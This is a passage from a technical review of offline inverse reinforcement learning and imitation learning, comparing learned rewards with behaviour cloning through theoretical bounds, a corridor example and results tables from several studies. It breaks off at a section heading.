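In practice, the algorithm maximises a more tractable approximation of the likelihood, L̂. Zeng and colleagues prove that

|L(θ) − L̂(θ)| ≤ γC/(1 − γ) × E[ ‖P(· | s, a) − P̂(· | s, a)‖₁ ]

Here P is the true dynamics, P̂ is the model, and C bounds the size of the model's state values. The average on the right is over the states and actions that the expert visits, so errors elsewhere do not enter the bound. If Ω is the set of state-action pairs that the expert visits and S_E is the set of states, the number of transitions needed is of the order of

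C²|Ω||S_E| / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(|Ω|/δ)

with enough of them for every pair in Ω. The reward that maximises L̂ then has a likelihood within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the reward is linear in known features, any point where the gradient of L̂ is zero has the same guarantee.

The theorem concerns only the data used to learn the dynamics model. It assumes that the expert's average behaviour is known exactly, so it gives no bound on the number of demonstrations needed. The coverage condition is also strict, because an expert that follows a softmax policy takes every action with nonzero probability, and Ω therefore contains every action in every state the expert can reach.

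The guarantee needs less coverage when the expert is deterministic, but it then allows uninformative rewards, because "best possible" means best in the *estimated* model. Suppose a learner has only D_E, and its network predicts that L has the same effect as R. The model is exact for everything the expert did, but because both actions lead to the same place in it, no reward that depends only on the state can explain why the expert chose R. Without a penalty, all such rewards have the same likelihood and satisfy the theorem equally well. The resulting policy is random and earns 1.87 from state 2 in the real corridor.

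A penalty of 3 on the unrecorded action L would make the policy choose R 95% of the time in states 2 to 4. The reward would still keep its starting value, because in this model every simulated trajectory visits the same states as the expert's. The imitation would therefore come from the penalty alone. To learn what the expert wanted, the learner needs data on the actions the expert rejected, even though the theorem does not require such data in this case.

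### More demonstrations or better model data

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots with 1, 5 or 10 expert trajectories of 1,000 steps each. They trained the dynamics model on three kinds of data. "Medium" data are a million transitions from a partly trained policy. "Medium-replay" data are everything an agent recorded while training to a set level of performance. "Medium-expert" data combine the medium data with a million transitions from an expert-level policy, with no reward attached. The table gives the average return over six runs as a percentage of the expert's return.

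| Robot | Data for the model | 1,000 expert steps | 5,000 expert steps | 10,000 expert steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | medium | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Hopper | medium-replay | 68 | 87 | 82 |
| Hopper | medium-expert | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Hopper | none (behaviour cloning) | 24 | 80 | 92 |
| Half-cheetah | medium | 64 | 63 | 63 |
| Half-cheetah | medium-replay | 77 | 76 | 77 |
| Half-cheetah | medium-expert | 89 | 92 | 93 |
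| Half-cheetah | none (behaviour cloning) | 23 | 37 | 41 |
| Walker | medium | 78 | 74 | 78 |
| Walker | medium-replay | 78 | 74 | 76 |
| Walker | medium-expert | 77 | 78 | 81 |
| Walker | none (behaviour cloning) | 24 | 43 | 53 |

The half-cheetah results give the clearest evidence that poor coverage and too few demonstrations are separate problems. Ten times as many demonstrations changed the score by at most four points, but with a single demonstration, training the dynamics model on better data raised the score from 64 to 89. One complete trajectory was apparently enough to show the agent what to aim for, and the model's data determined how close it could get.

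The hopper had both problems. With medium data, its score rose from 50 to 70 as demonstrations were added, then levelled off. By that point plain cloning did better, reaching 92 with ten trajectories, so a model trained on poor data can be worse than no model. The walker's score hardly changed with either kind of extra data, so something else, perhaps the policy optimisation, must have held it back.

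The hopper's score of 95 with one demonstration is impressive, but it does not show that 1,000 expert steps contained enough information for the task, because the model had also learned from a million unlabelled steps by an equally skilled policy. Few applications have such data. Results also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points for the hopper's score of 50. The settings for MOPO came from earlier work that had fine-tuned them for strong performance, which is difficult to repeat for a new task without a known reward.

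In a separate test, Zeng and colleagues used the reward learned with medium-expert data to label the medium-replay transitions, then ran MOPO on the labelled data to compute a new policy. This policy performed about as well as the one they got by running the whole method on medium-replay data. The learned reward was thus useful beyond the data it came from. The result also suggests that policy-optimisation error caused most of the shortfall on medium-replay data, since a reward learned from better data did not remove the shortfall.

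Both data sets came from the same robots with the same physics, so this is an easy test of transfer. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a harder test that scores a reward by its worst result over 1,000 unseen versions of the dynamics. In that paper, the learner chooses the dynamics under which the expert demonstrates, which a batch learner cannot do.

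### CLARE and its three sources of loss

*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies pessimism to the learned reward itself. It also alternates between policy and reward updates in an ensemble model. Each reward update lowers the reward on simulated steps and raises it on expert steps, as in Offline ML-IRL, but also gives every recorded step a weight that depends on the model's uncertainty at that step.

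The reason for the weights is a bound on the loss in true return. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and returns are averaged per step, the loss is at most

2γ/(1 − γ) × (model error where the policy goes) + 2 × (distance from the policy's simulated visits to the recorded expert visits) + 2 × (distance from the recorded expert visits to the expert's true visits)

All three quantities use total variation, which measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. More non-expert data can shrink the first term, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records for each pair, but only more or longer demonstrations can shrink the third. In the corridor, the three recorded steps put a third of the expert's visits in each of states 2, 3 and 4, while the true discounted shares are 10%, 9% and 81%. The total variation between these two distributions is 0.48,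 which contributes 0.95 to the bound however many random transitions the learner adds.

The first two terms conflict because copying the demonstrations closely may require the policy to go where the model is inaccurate. For γ = 0.9, the model error is multiplied by 18, so even a small error can outweigh the distance from the expert. The policy that minimises the bound departs from an expert step if the model's error there exceeds its lowest error anywhere by more than 1/9.

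The practical version of CLARE replaces the unknown model error with an uncertainty estimate and a threshold u. Its weights cancel the reward increase on expert steps whose uncertainty is above u, and spread the same total increase evenly over all recorded steps below u, whether or not an expert took them. If no expert steps are above u, CLARE becomes ordinary maximum entropy IRL. If 40% of them are, it aims 40% of the policy's visits at whatever behaviour the model predicts well.

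Whether this caution helps depends on who produced the well-predicted data. Yue and colleagues found that performance improved as they lowered u, but they tested this only on expert data, where the reward could only move to other expert steps. Their main experiments used 10,000 transitions in total, and the table shows the average true return over seven runs.

| Robot | Average return in the expert data | 10,000 expert steps | 5,000 expert and 5,000 medium steps | 5,000 expert and 5,000 random steps |
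|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 5,010 | 4,991 | 3,613 | 2,874 |
| Hopper | 3,603 | 2,605 | 2,135 | 1,892 |
| Ant | 5,173 | 3,940 | 3,879 | 1,960 |
| Half-cheetah | 10,749 | 4,975 | 4,889 | 1,114 |

The last two columns have the same number of expert steps, so the difference between them comes from the non-expert half. Medium data were better than random data for every robot, and much better for the ant and half-cheetah. For these two robots, replacing half of the expert steps with medium ones barely reduced performance.

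When Zeng and colleagues ran CLARE on the half-cheetah, it scored only between 241 and 2,021. They argue that CLARE copies the behaviour in the combined data, which is mostly poor when demonstrations are scarce. The weights do pull CLARE towards poor behaviour, but the pull is proportional to f and vanishes if the model predicts all the expert's steps well. Half of the mixed data in the original tests came from the expert, compared with at most 1% in Zeng and colleagues' tests when the model learned from a million medium transitions. A badly chosen threshold could also explain some of the gap.

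### Conservative values in place of a model

Park (2025) avoids the model altogether.

 The method in *BiCQL-ML* alternates between two regressions on recorded transitions. The first estimates a Q-function for the current reward with conservative Q-learning, which holds down the values of actions missing from the data. The second fits a new reward to

Q(s, a) − γ log Σ exp Q(s′, a′)

where the sum is over the actions a′ in the next state. This is CSI's formula with a soft maximum in place of the ordinary one. The learner therefore needs no simulated trajectories, and it computes no separate policy until the reward is finished.

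If the Q-function matched the current reward exactly, the second regression would return that reward unchanged. What moves the reward is the conservative term, which for each recorded step equals

log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) = −log π(a | s)

with π the softmax policy for Q. This is the loss that behaviour cloning would minimise, and the algorithm applies it to all the recorded data. When most of the data are poor, it makes poor actions look likely too. The printed algorithm then fits the reward to expert steps only, but the formula in the text uses every transition, which would leave nothing to distinguish the expert from anyone else.

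With one expert trajectory, BiCQL-ML beat cloning and two other imitation methods on three of four simulated robots, and came slightly behind one of them, ValueDICE, on the half-cheetah. Park did not compare it with Offline ML-IRL or CLARE, so the experiments do not show whether dropping the dynamics model helps. Park also trained the final policies with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that normally learns by interaction, and measured progress in environment steps. The results are therefore evidence more about the learned reward than about a complete batch method.

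### Running the model backwards

A forward model is least useful to an agent that has strayed from the expert's path. As a simulated trajectory gets longer, it tends to drift further from the demonstrations, and the learner knows less about which of its actions are good. *Offline Imitation Learning with Model-based Reverse Augmentation* (Shao, Shi et al., 2024) proposes SRA, which instead uses a reverse model to predict the state that came before a given state and action. SRA works backward from an expert state to generate five-step trajectories that all end there, so each is a possible route back.

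In the corridor, a reverse model given state 2 and action R should produce (1, R, 2), the transition out of state 1. It could do this even if the data lacked that transition, by extending the pattern in (2, R, 3) and (3, R, 4). But if a wall separated states 1 and 2, the same extrapolation would produce a false transition through the wall. SRA has no explicit penalty for such errors.

SRA uses flat rewards instead of inferring a reward in the usual sense, then runs the offline reinforcement learning algorithm IQL on the recorded and generated steps. As the policy becomes confident in more states, those states become new end points for the reverse trajectories. Shao and colleagues compared SRA with other methods using five expert trajectories and three runs. The table shows three of their 14 settings, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

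| Method | Medium maze | Large maze | Hopper, medium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 44.6 | 15.5 | 72.9 |
| CLARE, with IQL | 33.5 | 18.6 | 82.2 |
| MILO, imitation in a forward model | 47.9 | 51.2 | 75.0 |
| Flat rewards with IQL, no model | 83.0 | 108 | 59.5 |
| SRA without expanding end points | 110 | 92.0 | 69.2 |
| SRA | 147 | 150 | 90.2 |

SRA scored best in all six maze settings, where the agent often starts far from any demonstration, but in only four of the eight robot settings. The forward-model methods did badly in the mazes, which fits the argument that caution keeps a policy close to the expert's path and teaches it little about returning to it. But reversing the model was not enough by itself, since in the large maze the reverse-model version with fixed end points did no better than flat rewards without a model.

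### Using the expert set twice

Demonstrations contain indirect evidence about actions the expert did not take. If the reward is known, an expert's choice of R over L implies that L leads somewhere worse. Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, use this inference to improve a dynamics model. Their method, inverse transition learning, uses the expert set first to count observed transitions and then to constrain the model. It looks for the transition probabilities closest to the observed frequencies under which

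- every action the expert took in a state is worth at least ε more than every action the expert did not take there, and
- the actions the expert took in the same state differ in value by at most ε.

With the true reward, these constraints would prevent the mistaken shortcut in the corridor. If L in state 2 led to state 4, its value would be 9, higher than that of the expert's action. If it led to state 3, its value would be 8.1, the same as the expert's action, and any positive ε rules out such a tie. The constraints alone cannot determine whether L leads to state 1 or leaves the agent in state 2.

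Inverse transition learning can help a lot when data are scarce. In ten small random environments, its policies chose a nearly optimal action in 76% of states, compared with 43% for policies from a model based only on counts. An older method, which adjusts the dynamics by gradient steps to make the expert's actions more likely, reached 54%. Knowing that an action is bad for one goal does not always show where the action leads, and the advantage shrank when Benac and colleagues changed the reward after learning the dynamics. Inverse transition learning then reached 50%, and the count-based model 46%.

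They also applied the method to intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. Its policy always chose a treatment that clinicians had used in the same state, compared with 52% of the time for the count-based model. The constraints nearly require this agreement, and it does not show whether patients would have recovered.

The main method needs the reward as an input, which makes it difficult to use for IRL. Benac and colleagues also present a version that learns reward and dynamics together. On a 5 × 5 grid, its average return was 115.4, almost as high as the 115.7 achieved with the true reward. But this version started from a prior reward of 10 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so the expert's destination was already specified.

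Without such a hint, the demonstrations are consistent with both the true corridor and one that has the shortcut and equal rewards in states 3 and 4. The single non-expert transition (2, L, 1) rules out the shortcut.

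## Choosing between a learned reward and direct imitation

A learner that infers a reward must then optimise it, and with few demonstrations this optimisation often fails on actions the data do not cover. Behaviour cloning skips this step, so a default value or faulty dynamics model cannot make the agent deviate from the expert's behaviour. But it also cannot use the dynamics or adapt when they change.

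### The case for cloning

In their 2013 paper, Piot and colleagues prove a bound on how much true return a cloned policy can lose. Let ε be the share of training states in which the clone's action differs from the expert's. For any reward R,

E[ V^expert − V^clone ] ≤ 2C‖R‖ε / (1 − γ)²

The average is over the distribution the training states came from. The coefficient C compares that distribution with the states the expert reaches later, and equals 1 if the training states follow the expert's long-run distribution.

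The proof shows why 1/(1 − γ) appears twice. The clone can lose return only through states where it disagrees with the expert, and one wrong action there lowers the return by at most 2‖R‖/(1 − γ), the largest possible difference between two values. The clone can disagree at every step of the expert's path, and the discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ), which gives the second factor.

Suppose a clone in the corridor goes left in state 2 by mistake and right everywhere else. If it starts in state 2, it moves back and forth between states 1 and 2 and loses 8.1. From states 3 and 4 it loses nothing, so the average loss over the three recorded states is 2.7. With ε = 1/3 and C = 2.71, the bound is 181, although no loss in the corridor can exceed 10.

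Piot and colleagues still found the cloning bound better than SCIRL's. The coefficient in SCIRL's bound can exceed 1 even when the training states follow the expert's long-run distribution, and the bound has an extra term for errors in the feature expectations. They conclude that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds errors. The cloning bound also limits the loss in true return, while SCIRL's limits the expert's shortfall under the learned reward, which can be small even if that reward is useless.

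These bounds don't prove that cloning performs better. An upper bound limits only the worst case, and a looser one may just reflect a cruder proof. The value of ε also differs between the two bounds, since SCIRL's classifier works from feature expectations and may make fewer mistakes with the same data. The cloning bound holds for every reward of a given size, so it is the same whether a wrong action does little harm or ruins the episode. In the experiments, the amount of harm a wrong action did determined which method performed better.

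### One hundred random decision problems

Piot and colleagues compared cloning with SCIRL and Relative Entropy IRL on 100 Garnets, random problems like those they later used to test RCAL, but smaller. Each had 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions and 2 to 5 possible next states per action, with γ = 0.99. For every problem and setting, they drew 100 expert data sets, each a single trajectory of 50 to 500 steps. They measured the share of the expert's true value that each policy lost, averaged over all states.

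They then changed the dynamics by creating 50 versions of each problem in which every action could lead to the same next states as before, but with different probabilities. They used the original expert's unchanged policy as a benchmark, since it is the best any imitator could do without adapting.

| True reward | Original dynamics | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| A random value for every state and action | Cloning does better as the data grow | Cloning does better, and the expert's old policy loses little |
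| Nonzero for at most 2% of state-action pairs | IRL does better | With enough data, IRL beats even the expert's old policy |
| A random value for every state, whatever the action | IRL does better, by more than with sparse rewards | IRL beats the expert's old policy with less data |

Piot and colleagues explain the pattern by how much immediate information each reward provides. When every action has its own reward, the best choice depends mostly on the present step, and a mistake does little harm because the next state offers similar rewards. However, an IRL method must then estimate hundreds of separate values. When the reward depends only on the state, an action matters only for where it leads, so one mistake can put the agent on a bad path. The reward also has a simpler structure to learn. They offer this as an interpretation, without a supporting theorem.

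Cloning's win with dense rewards is more convincing than IRL's win with sparse and state-only rewards, because cloning was at a disadvantage. The IRL methods computed their policies with the exact dynamics, including the altered ones, while cloning used a classifier that had only the demonstrations. The classifier also treated each state separately, so it had no basis for choosing an action in a state that was missing from the trajectory. IRL's win therefore came partly from knowing the dynamics. In later work by the same researchers, where planning relied on expert transitions alone, the IRL methods failed and RCAL, itself a form of classification, did best.

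### How many demonstrations imitation needs

In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) prove that cloning a deterministic expert from N trajectories loses at most on the order of |S|H²/N on average, in problems with |S| states and episodes of H steps. They also prove that no learner can improve on that order in the worst case. This limit holds for methods that infer a reward, and even for a learner that can act in the environment and ask the expert for advice during N episodes.

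The H² factor comes from compounding errors. If the clone makes its first mistake at step t and never recovers, it loses the reward from the remaining H − t + 1 steps. A chance ε of a mistake at each step therefore adds up to a loss of about εH². In the hardest problems, the learner has no information about what the expert would do in an unrecorded state or where the actions lead from there.

Knowing the transitions removes the second gap. For a deterministic expert, Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm, MIMIC-MD, that copies the expert in every recorded state. Elsewhere it chooses actions that bring its visits close to the expert's recorded ones. Its loss is at most of the order of

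min{ |S|H^1.5 / N, H√(|S|/N) }

and no method can get below |S|H/N in the worst case. Take 100 states, 100 steps and a target loss of 10 out of a possible 100. Ignoring constants, cloning needs 100,000 demonstrations and MIMIC-MD needs 10,000. This is the strongest theoretical reason to collect non-expert transitions. The theorem assumes exact knowledge of the dynamics, however, and does not say how many transitions would be an adequate substitute.

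These numbers look hopeless for anyone with a handful of trajectories, but they allow the expert to follow a different rule at every time step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study cloning that maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions over a given class of policies, Π. If the class contains a deterministic expert and the total reward in an episode is at most B, the loss from n demonstrations is of the order of

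B log|Π| / n

The length of the episode affects the bound only through B. The bound is easy to derive when all the policies are deterministic. A policy that departs from the expert in a share p of episodes agrees with all n demonstrations with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. So it is unlikely that any policy in the class both fits the data and departs from the expert in a share of episodes much larger than log|Π|/n, and each of those episodes reduces the return by at most B.

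With two actions in each of 100 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible fixed rules, so log|Π| is 69 and the example above needs about 700 demonstrations. If the rule can change at every step, log|Π| is 100 times as large and the example needs about 70,000, close to the earlier figure. Most of the demonstrations that a long horizon seemed to require were therefore needed to learn a separate policy for each step. A small neural network that applies the same weights throughout an episode does not need these extra demonstrations.

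Foster and colleagues prove that the quadratic dependence on the episode length H can return if the expert is stochastic and every step carries a reward, unless the expert's choices make little difference to the return. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policy's loss did not grow with H once they normalized the total reward.

A cloned policy with low classification error can still fail, because its own mistakes determine which states it meets. *Physical AI* (2026) cites the robomimic study, which compared six offline algorithms on five simulated and three real manipulation tasks. In that study, low error on held-out demonstrations did not reliably predict task completion. The review recommends checking coverage, the use of past observations and training choices before blaming supervised learning itself.

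### When the learner cannot copy the expert

Foster and colleagues' main result assumes that some policy in the class matches the expert exactly. This assumption fails if the expert sees things that the agent's sensors do not detect, or if a robot's joints cannot reproduce a human movement. Theorists call a learner in this situation misspecified.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show that the horizon H then matters again. They measure the mismatch between the expert's and learner's trajectories by the squared Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 to 2. Even if the best policy in the class has a mismatch of only ε², ordinary cloning may return one with a mismatch of the order of ε²H. For example, if the best possible mismatch is 0.001, the cloned policy's mismatch could be about 0.1 over 100 steps.

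They also show that, without interaction, a modified form of cloning guarantees a factor of roughly H in general, but it requires the expert's action probabilities, which recorded actions do not provide. No objective that sums separate losses for each step can do substantially better, including those used by interactive imitation methods. A different estimator reduces the factor to a constant using demonstrations alone, so the data contain enough information, but it requires a search over pairs of policies that is computationally impractical.

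Methods that infer a reward can avoid the problem, but so far they do so by acting in the environment. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) repeatedly reset the agent to states from the demonstrations and improve its policy from there under the current reward. If the policy class can capture most of the improvement available in those states under any reward, the loss from misspecification grows only in proportion to H. When demonstrations are scarce, the method also starts the agent from states in other offline data. A batch learner could try this method only inside a learned dynamics model, where the guarantee would no longer hold as stated.

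*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) identifies another gain that depends on interaction. Adversarial imitation alternates between finding a reward that separates the expert from the current policy and improving the policy under that reward. For a deterministic expert in a random environment, it needs on the order of log(N_R)/ε² demonstrations to bring the loss below ε, where N_R measures the number of candidate rewards. Cloning needs log|Π|/ε, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. For a loss of 0.1, inferring a reward saves demonstrations only if log(N_R) is less than a tenth of log|Π|.

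*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) explains why interaction keeps appearing. An expert who picks arbitrarily among equally good actions may have a complicated policy but a simple Q-function. Their algorithm, OVI, needs to represent only the Q-function, provided it can run its own policy and query the expert at the states it reaches. With ten rounds of queries, OVI beat both cloning and an offline value-based method, most clearly when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. They also prove that no offline method can get this benefit from expert trajectories alone without stronger assumptions. Some value-based methods fall short of the expert even with unlimited offline data. The proofs do not cover a learner that also has non-expert transitions (D_N), so they do not show how much of the benefit those transitions could restore.

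### Testing whether rewards transfer

If neither the dynamics nor the discount factor will change, a learned reward may add little. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, under the softmax model used by van der Laan and colleagues, the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, used as a reward, gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the true reward. A perfect clone of the expert therefore contains all the information needed to rank policies.

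A learned reward can still work after the environment changes, which is the usual argument for learning one, but this depends on which of the many equivalent rewards the learner has found. In the corridor, a clone, the shaped reward from the start and SCIRL's reward are all equally good at first. Suppose someone then reverses the controls, so that R moves the agent left and L moves it right. The clone keeps choosing R, ends up in state 1 and loses the full 8.1. Even an agent that knows about the reversal fails in the same way if it uses the shaped reward, which is zero for R and negative for L. With SCIRL's reward, which depends only on the state and rises towards state 4, that agent switches to L and reaches the goal.

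*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures this effect. Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten environments, each with 20 states and five actions, in which the expert pursued the same reward under different dynamics. Each method received 100 expert trajectories. The table gives each method's worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "evenly diverse" sets, rewards transferred poorly between every pair of environments, while in the "unevenly diverse" sets some pairs were much more alike than others.

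| Method | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| RIME, imitation across several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, environments chosen by the learner | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse than a clone in both cases, even though the agent could compute a new optimal policy for every test environment. More demonstrations would not have solved this. Villin and colleagues split the loss in a new environment into a part that shrinks as demonstrations are added and a bias that does not. The bias comes from aspects of the reward that had no effect on behaviour in the training environments but do affect it in the new one.

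Demonstrations from varied environments reduced the loss by more than 80% in the evenly diverse sets. RIME, which learns a single policy from several environments, achieved most of this reduction, so the variety of the data mattered more than learning a reward. In the unevenly diverse sets, taking the environments in turn barely beat cloning. The large gain came from letting the learner choose where the expert demonstrated. In the batch setting, only the person planning the recordings could make that choice.

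This result is compatible with the 2013 study, even though rewards learned in a single environment transferred well there. In that study, IRL succeeded after a change only when the true reward was sparse or depended on the state alone. When each state-action pair had its own reward, cloning did better. The 2026 learners also estimated rewards from features of both states and actions, and Villin and colleagues judged them by their worst result instead of their average.

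*Inferring Transferable Rewards* uses small problems with known dynamics. In real environments, other factors can distort the learned reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people choose routes and activities, warns that a reward learned in one city may reflect its congestion or sensors more than its travellers' preferences. A dislike of unsafe roads might carry over to a new destination, but a habit produced by a missing bridge would not. The review recommends testing a reward in several environments before relying on it elsewhere.

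### Imitation can use non-expert data too

The comparison so far has given the non-expert set only to the methods that infer a reward. An imitator can use it as well, most simply by pooling it with the demonstrations and cloning everything. Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, compare this with cloning the expert set alone. Let η be the expert's share of the pooled trajectories, N_E the number of demonstrations, N the total number of trajectories, and β the policy behind the extra data. The two losses are at most of the order of

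- |S|H² / N_E for the expert set alone
- (1 − η) [ J(expert) − J(β) ] + |S|H² log(N) / N for the pooled data

Pooling shrinks the error from having too few trajectories but adds a term that no amount of data removes. Li and colleagues construct problems in which this term is unavoidable, because the extra data contain wrong actions in states that the expert visits. In such problems, pooling is worse than discarding the extra data once

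|S|H² / N_E < (1 − η) [ J(expert) − J(β) ]

apart from constants and logarithms. Many poor trajectories, a wide gap in quality and an adequate expert set all favour discarding. With few demonstrations, the left-hand side is often larger than any possible loss, so the inequality fails and the theory does not favour either choice.

The corridor shows that pooling can be worse even with one demonstration. Adding the five missing transitions to D_E gives every state one example of L and one of R. A clone that copies these frequencies acts at random and earns 1.87 from state 2, compared with 8.1 for a clone of D_E alone, yet LSPI needed these same five transitions. The 18 unlabelled copies of good steps that made flat rewards fail would not harm a pooled clone, which would treat them as further examples of R.

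In *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, an earlier version of the same work, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) sort the extra steps by state and action. In states the expert visits, expert actions help and any other actions do harm. Steps in states the expert never visits make little difference to the expected loss, because a clone that follows the expert never reaches them. If the policy that generated the extra data never enters the expert's states, pooling that data with the demonstrations has the same guarantee as cloning the demonstrations alone, however bad that policy is.

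### Weighted cloning, DemoDICE and DWBC

A more selective approach gives each recorded step a weight and clones the weighted data. In importance-weighted cloning, Li and colleagues train a classifier to separate the expert set from the pooled set. If c(s, a) is its output, the weight is

w(s, a) = c(s, a) / (1 − c(s, a))

For an ideal classifier, this equals p_E/p_U, the ratio used in the log-ratio reward, except that U here refers to the pooled set instead of the unlabelled one. Weighting the pooled data by this ratio makes them resemble expert data.

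With a classifier that treats every state and action separately, the method achieves nothing. Each step that is missing from the expert set gets a weight of zero, and the result is identical to cloning the demonstrations. In the corridor, the useful transition (1, R, 2) disappears in this way. A classifier that sees only the action, however, gives every R a weight of 2 and every L a weight of 0, so the clone learns to go right from state 1 too. The benefit comes entirely from generalisation. Li and colleagues prove that it is real when the features separate expert-like steps from the rest clearly enough. The loss is then at most of the order of

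|S|H² / (N_E + N_S/μ)

where N_S is the number of extra trajectories and μ is the largest ratio between the expert's visits to a state and action and those of the extra policy. If μ is 10, then 1,000 extra trajectories are worth 100 demonstrations.

DemoDICE, an earlier method, chooses its weights by first looking for a distribution of visits d that minimises

KL(d, p_E) + α KL(d, p_U)

subject to the condition that some policy could produce d under the dynamics. It then clones the pooled data with weights proportional to d/p_U. Transitions therefore influence the weights, which is not the case in Li and colleagues' method. The second term keeps d close to the available data, but it also means that DemoDICE may not recover the expert's policy even with unlimited data.

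DWBC (discriminator-weighted behaviour cloning) trains the classifier and the policy together. The classifier uses the positive-unlabelled loss described earlier and takes the policy's log-probability for each step as an additional input. Each extra step gets the weight 1/(1 − c), which is higher for steps that look more like the expert's but is never below 1. Poor steps therefore still have some influence on the policy, although DWBC weights the demonstrations separately to counter this.

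Li and colleagues compared these methods on four simulated robots with one expert trajectory each, and on five Atari games with 50,000 expert frames each. In the "replay" condition, the extra data were the training record of an agent learning the task. For the robots, this agent soon reached expert level, so most of its record was good. In the "noisy" condition, some of the extra data had corrupted action labels. For the robots, they were ten clean expert trajectories and five with random actions. The scores are averages on a scale where 0 is random performance and 100 is expert performance.

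| Method | Robots, replay | Robots, noisy | Atari, replay | Atari, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the expert set | 38 | 38 | 32 | 32 |
| Cloning the pooled data | 92 | 35 | 50 | 27 |
| DemoDICE | 94 | 49 | 48 | 31 |
| DWBC | 44 | 62 | 7 | 16 |
| Importance-weighted cloning | 94 | 69 | 50 | 36 |

When most of the extra data was good, pooling worked as well as any weighting scheme. In the noisy condition, pooling did slightly worse on average than cloning the expert set, but its effect varied widely between tasks. It raised the half-cheetah's return from 931 to 5,561 and cut the hopper's from 2,468 to 558. Importance weighting was the only method that did well in all four columns, though DWBC beat it on the hopper.

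A policy cloned from a single demonstration and good extra data came close to the expert's score, which makes direct imitation more competitive with IRL. These results are not evidence that weighting helps when the extra data is random, because weighting works only if that data includes some good behaviour. A learned reward can make better use of data that contains useful movements but few complete examples, as it did in RISE with play data.

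### Using a clone as a reward

The two approaches can also be combined. Watson, Huang and Heess, in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, argue that the choice between cloning and IRL depends on the quality and coverage of the demonstrations and on what else the learner knows about the environment. Their method, CSIL, begins with a clone π and a default policy p, such as a uniformly random one, and defines the reward

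r(s, a) = α [ log π(a | s) − log p(a | s) ]

This reward is positive for the expert's actions, negative for other actions in the same states, and zero where the clone has no data and falls back on p. The agent then improves the clone by optimising the reward with any further data it has.

In the corridor, suppose the clone chooses R with probability 0.9 in states 2 to 4 and 0.5 in state 1. With α = 1, the reward in states 2 to 4 is 0.59 for R and −1.61 for L, and in state 1 it is 0 for both. Staying in state 1 is worth 0 and leaving is worth 5.29, so a learner that has both transitions from state 1 learns to leave, even though the clone was undecided there. The plain log-probability reward was never positive. Subtracting log p adds 0.69 to it, so LSPI no longer prefers untried actions when it has only D_E. The method therefore combines the safe starting point with the use of extra transitions.

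CSIL relies on the cloned policy becoming uncertain away from the data. Watson and colleagues found that ordinary networks often do the opposite and choose extreme actions there, so they designed networks that return to the default policy. The reward also depends on the dynamics of the original environment, so it would fail just as the clone does if the corridor's controls were reversed.

### Matching the method to the task

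An engineer rarely knows the true reward but can often tell what kind it is. A goal such as reaching a place or finishing a job suggests a sparse or state-only reward, while a task in which each movement is scored suggests a dense one. In the table, "good" coverage means that the data show what other actions do in the expert's states and how to return to those states, or that the dynamics are known. The recommendations are starting points, since few experiments vary more than one of these conditions at a time.

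| True reward | Coverage | Quality of the extra data | New dynamics? | First method to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Expert steps only | No extra data | No | Cloning, or RCAL if rewards are probably sparse |
| Dense, action-dependent | Good | Mostly random | No | Cloning the expert set alone |
| Sparse or state-only | Good | Mostly random | No | A learned reward |
| Any | Poor | Mostly as good as the expert | No | Cloning the pooled data |
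| Any | Poor | Good and bad behaviour mixed | No | Importance-weighted cloning |
| Sparse or state-only | Good in the new environment | Any | Yes, with demonstrations from one environment | A learned reward that depends only on the state |
| Dense, action-dependent | Good in the new environment | Any | Yes, with demonstrations from one environment | Cloning, with new demonstrations if possible |
| Any | Good in the new environment | Any | Yes, with demonstrations from several different environments | A learned reward, compared with a clone trained on all of them |

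## Checking whether the reward produced the result

The usual way to evaluate a learned reward is to train a policy on it and observe what the policy does. The policy can do well even if the reward is wrong, because a cautious planner stays close to the recorded behaviour whatever reward it receives, and that behaviour may be good. The policy can also do poorly with a sound reward if the step that computes the policy goes wrong. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this way of evaluating rewards produces both false positives and false negatives.

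A false positive is easy to construct in the corridor. Suppose a planner has only D_E and gives every unrecorded action a value of −20, which is lower than any return possible with rewards between −1 and 1. If the reward is zero everywhere, R is worth 0 in states 2, 3 and 4, and L is worth −20. If we reverse the sign of the true reward, so that each step from state 4 gives a reward of −1, R is worth −8.1, −9 and −10 in those states, which is still better than −20. With either reward, the agent goes right from state 2 and earns the full true return of 8.1, even though the reversed reward penalises the goal.

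### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

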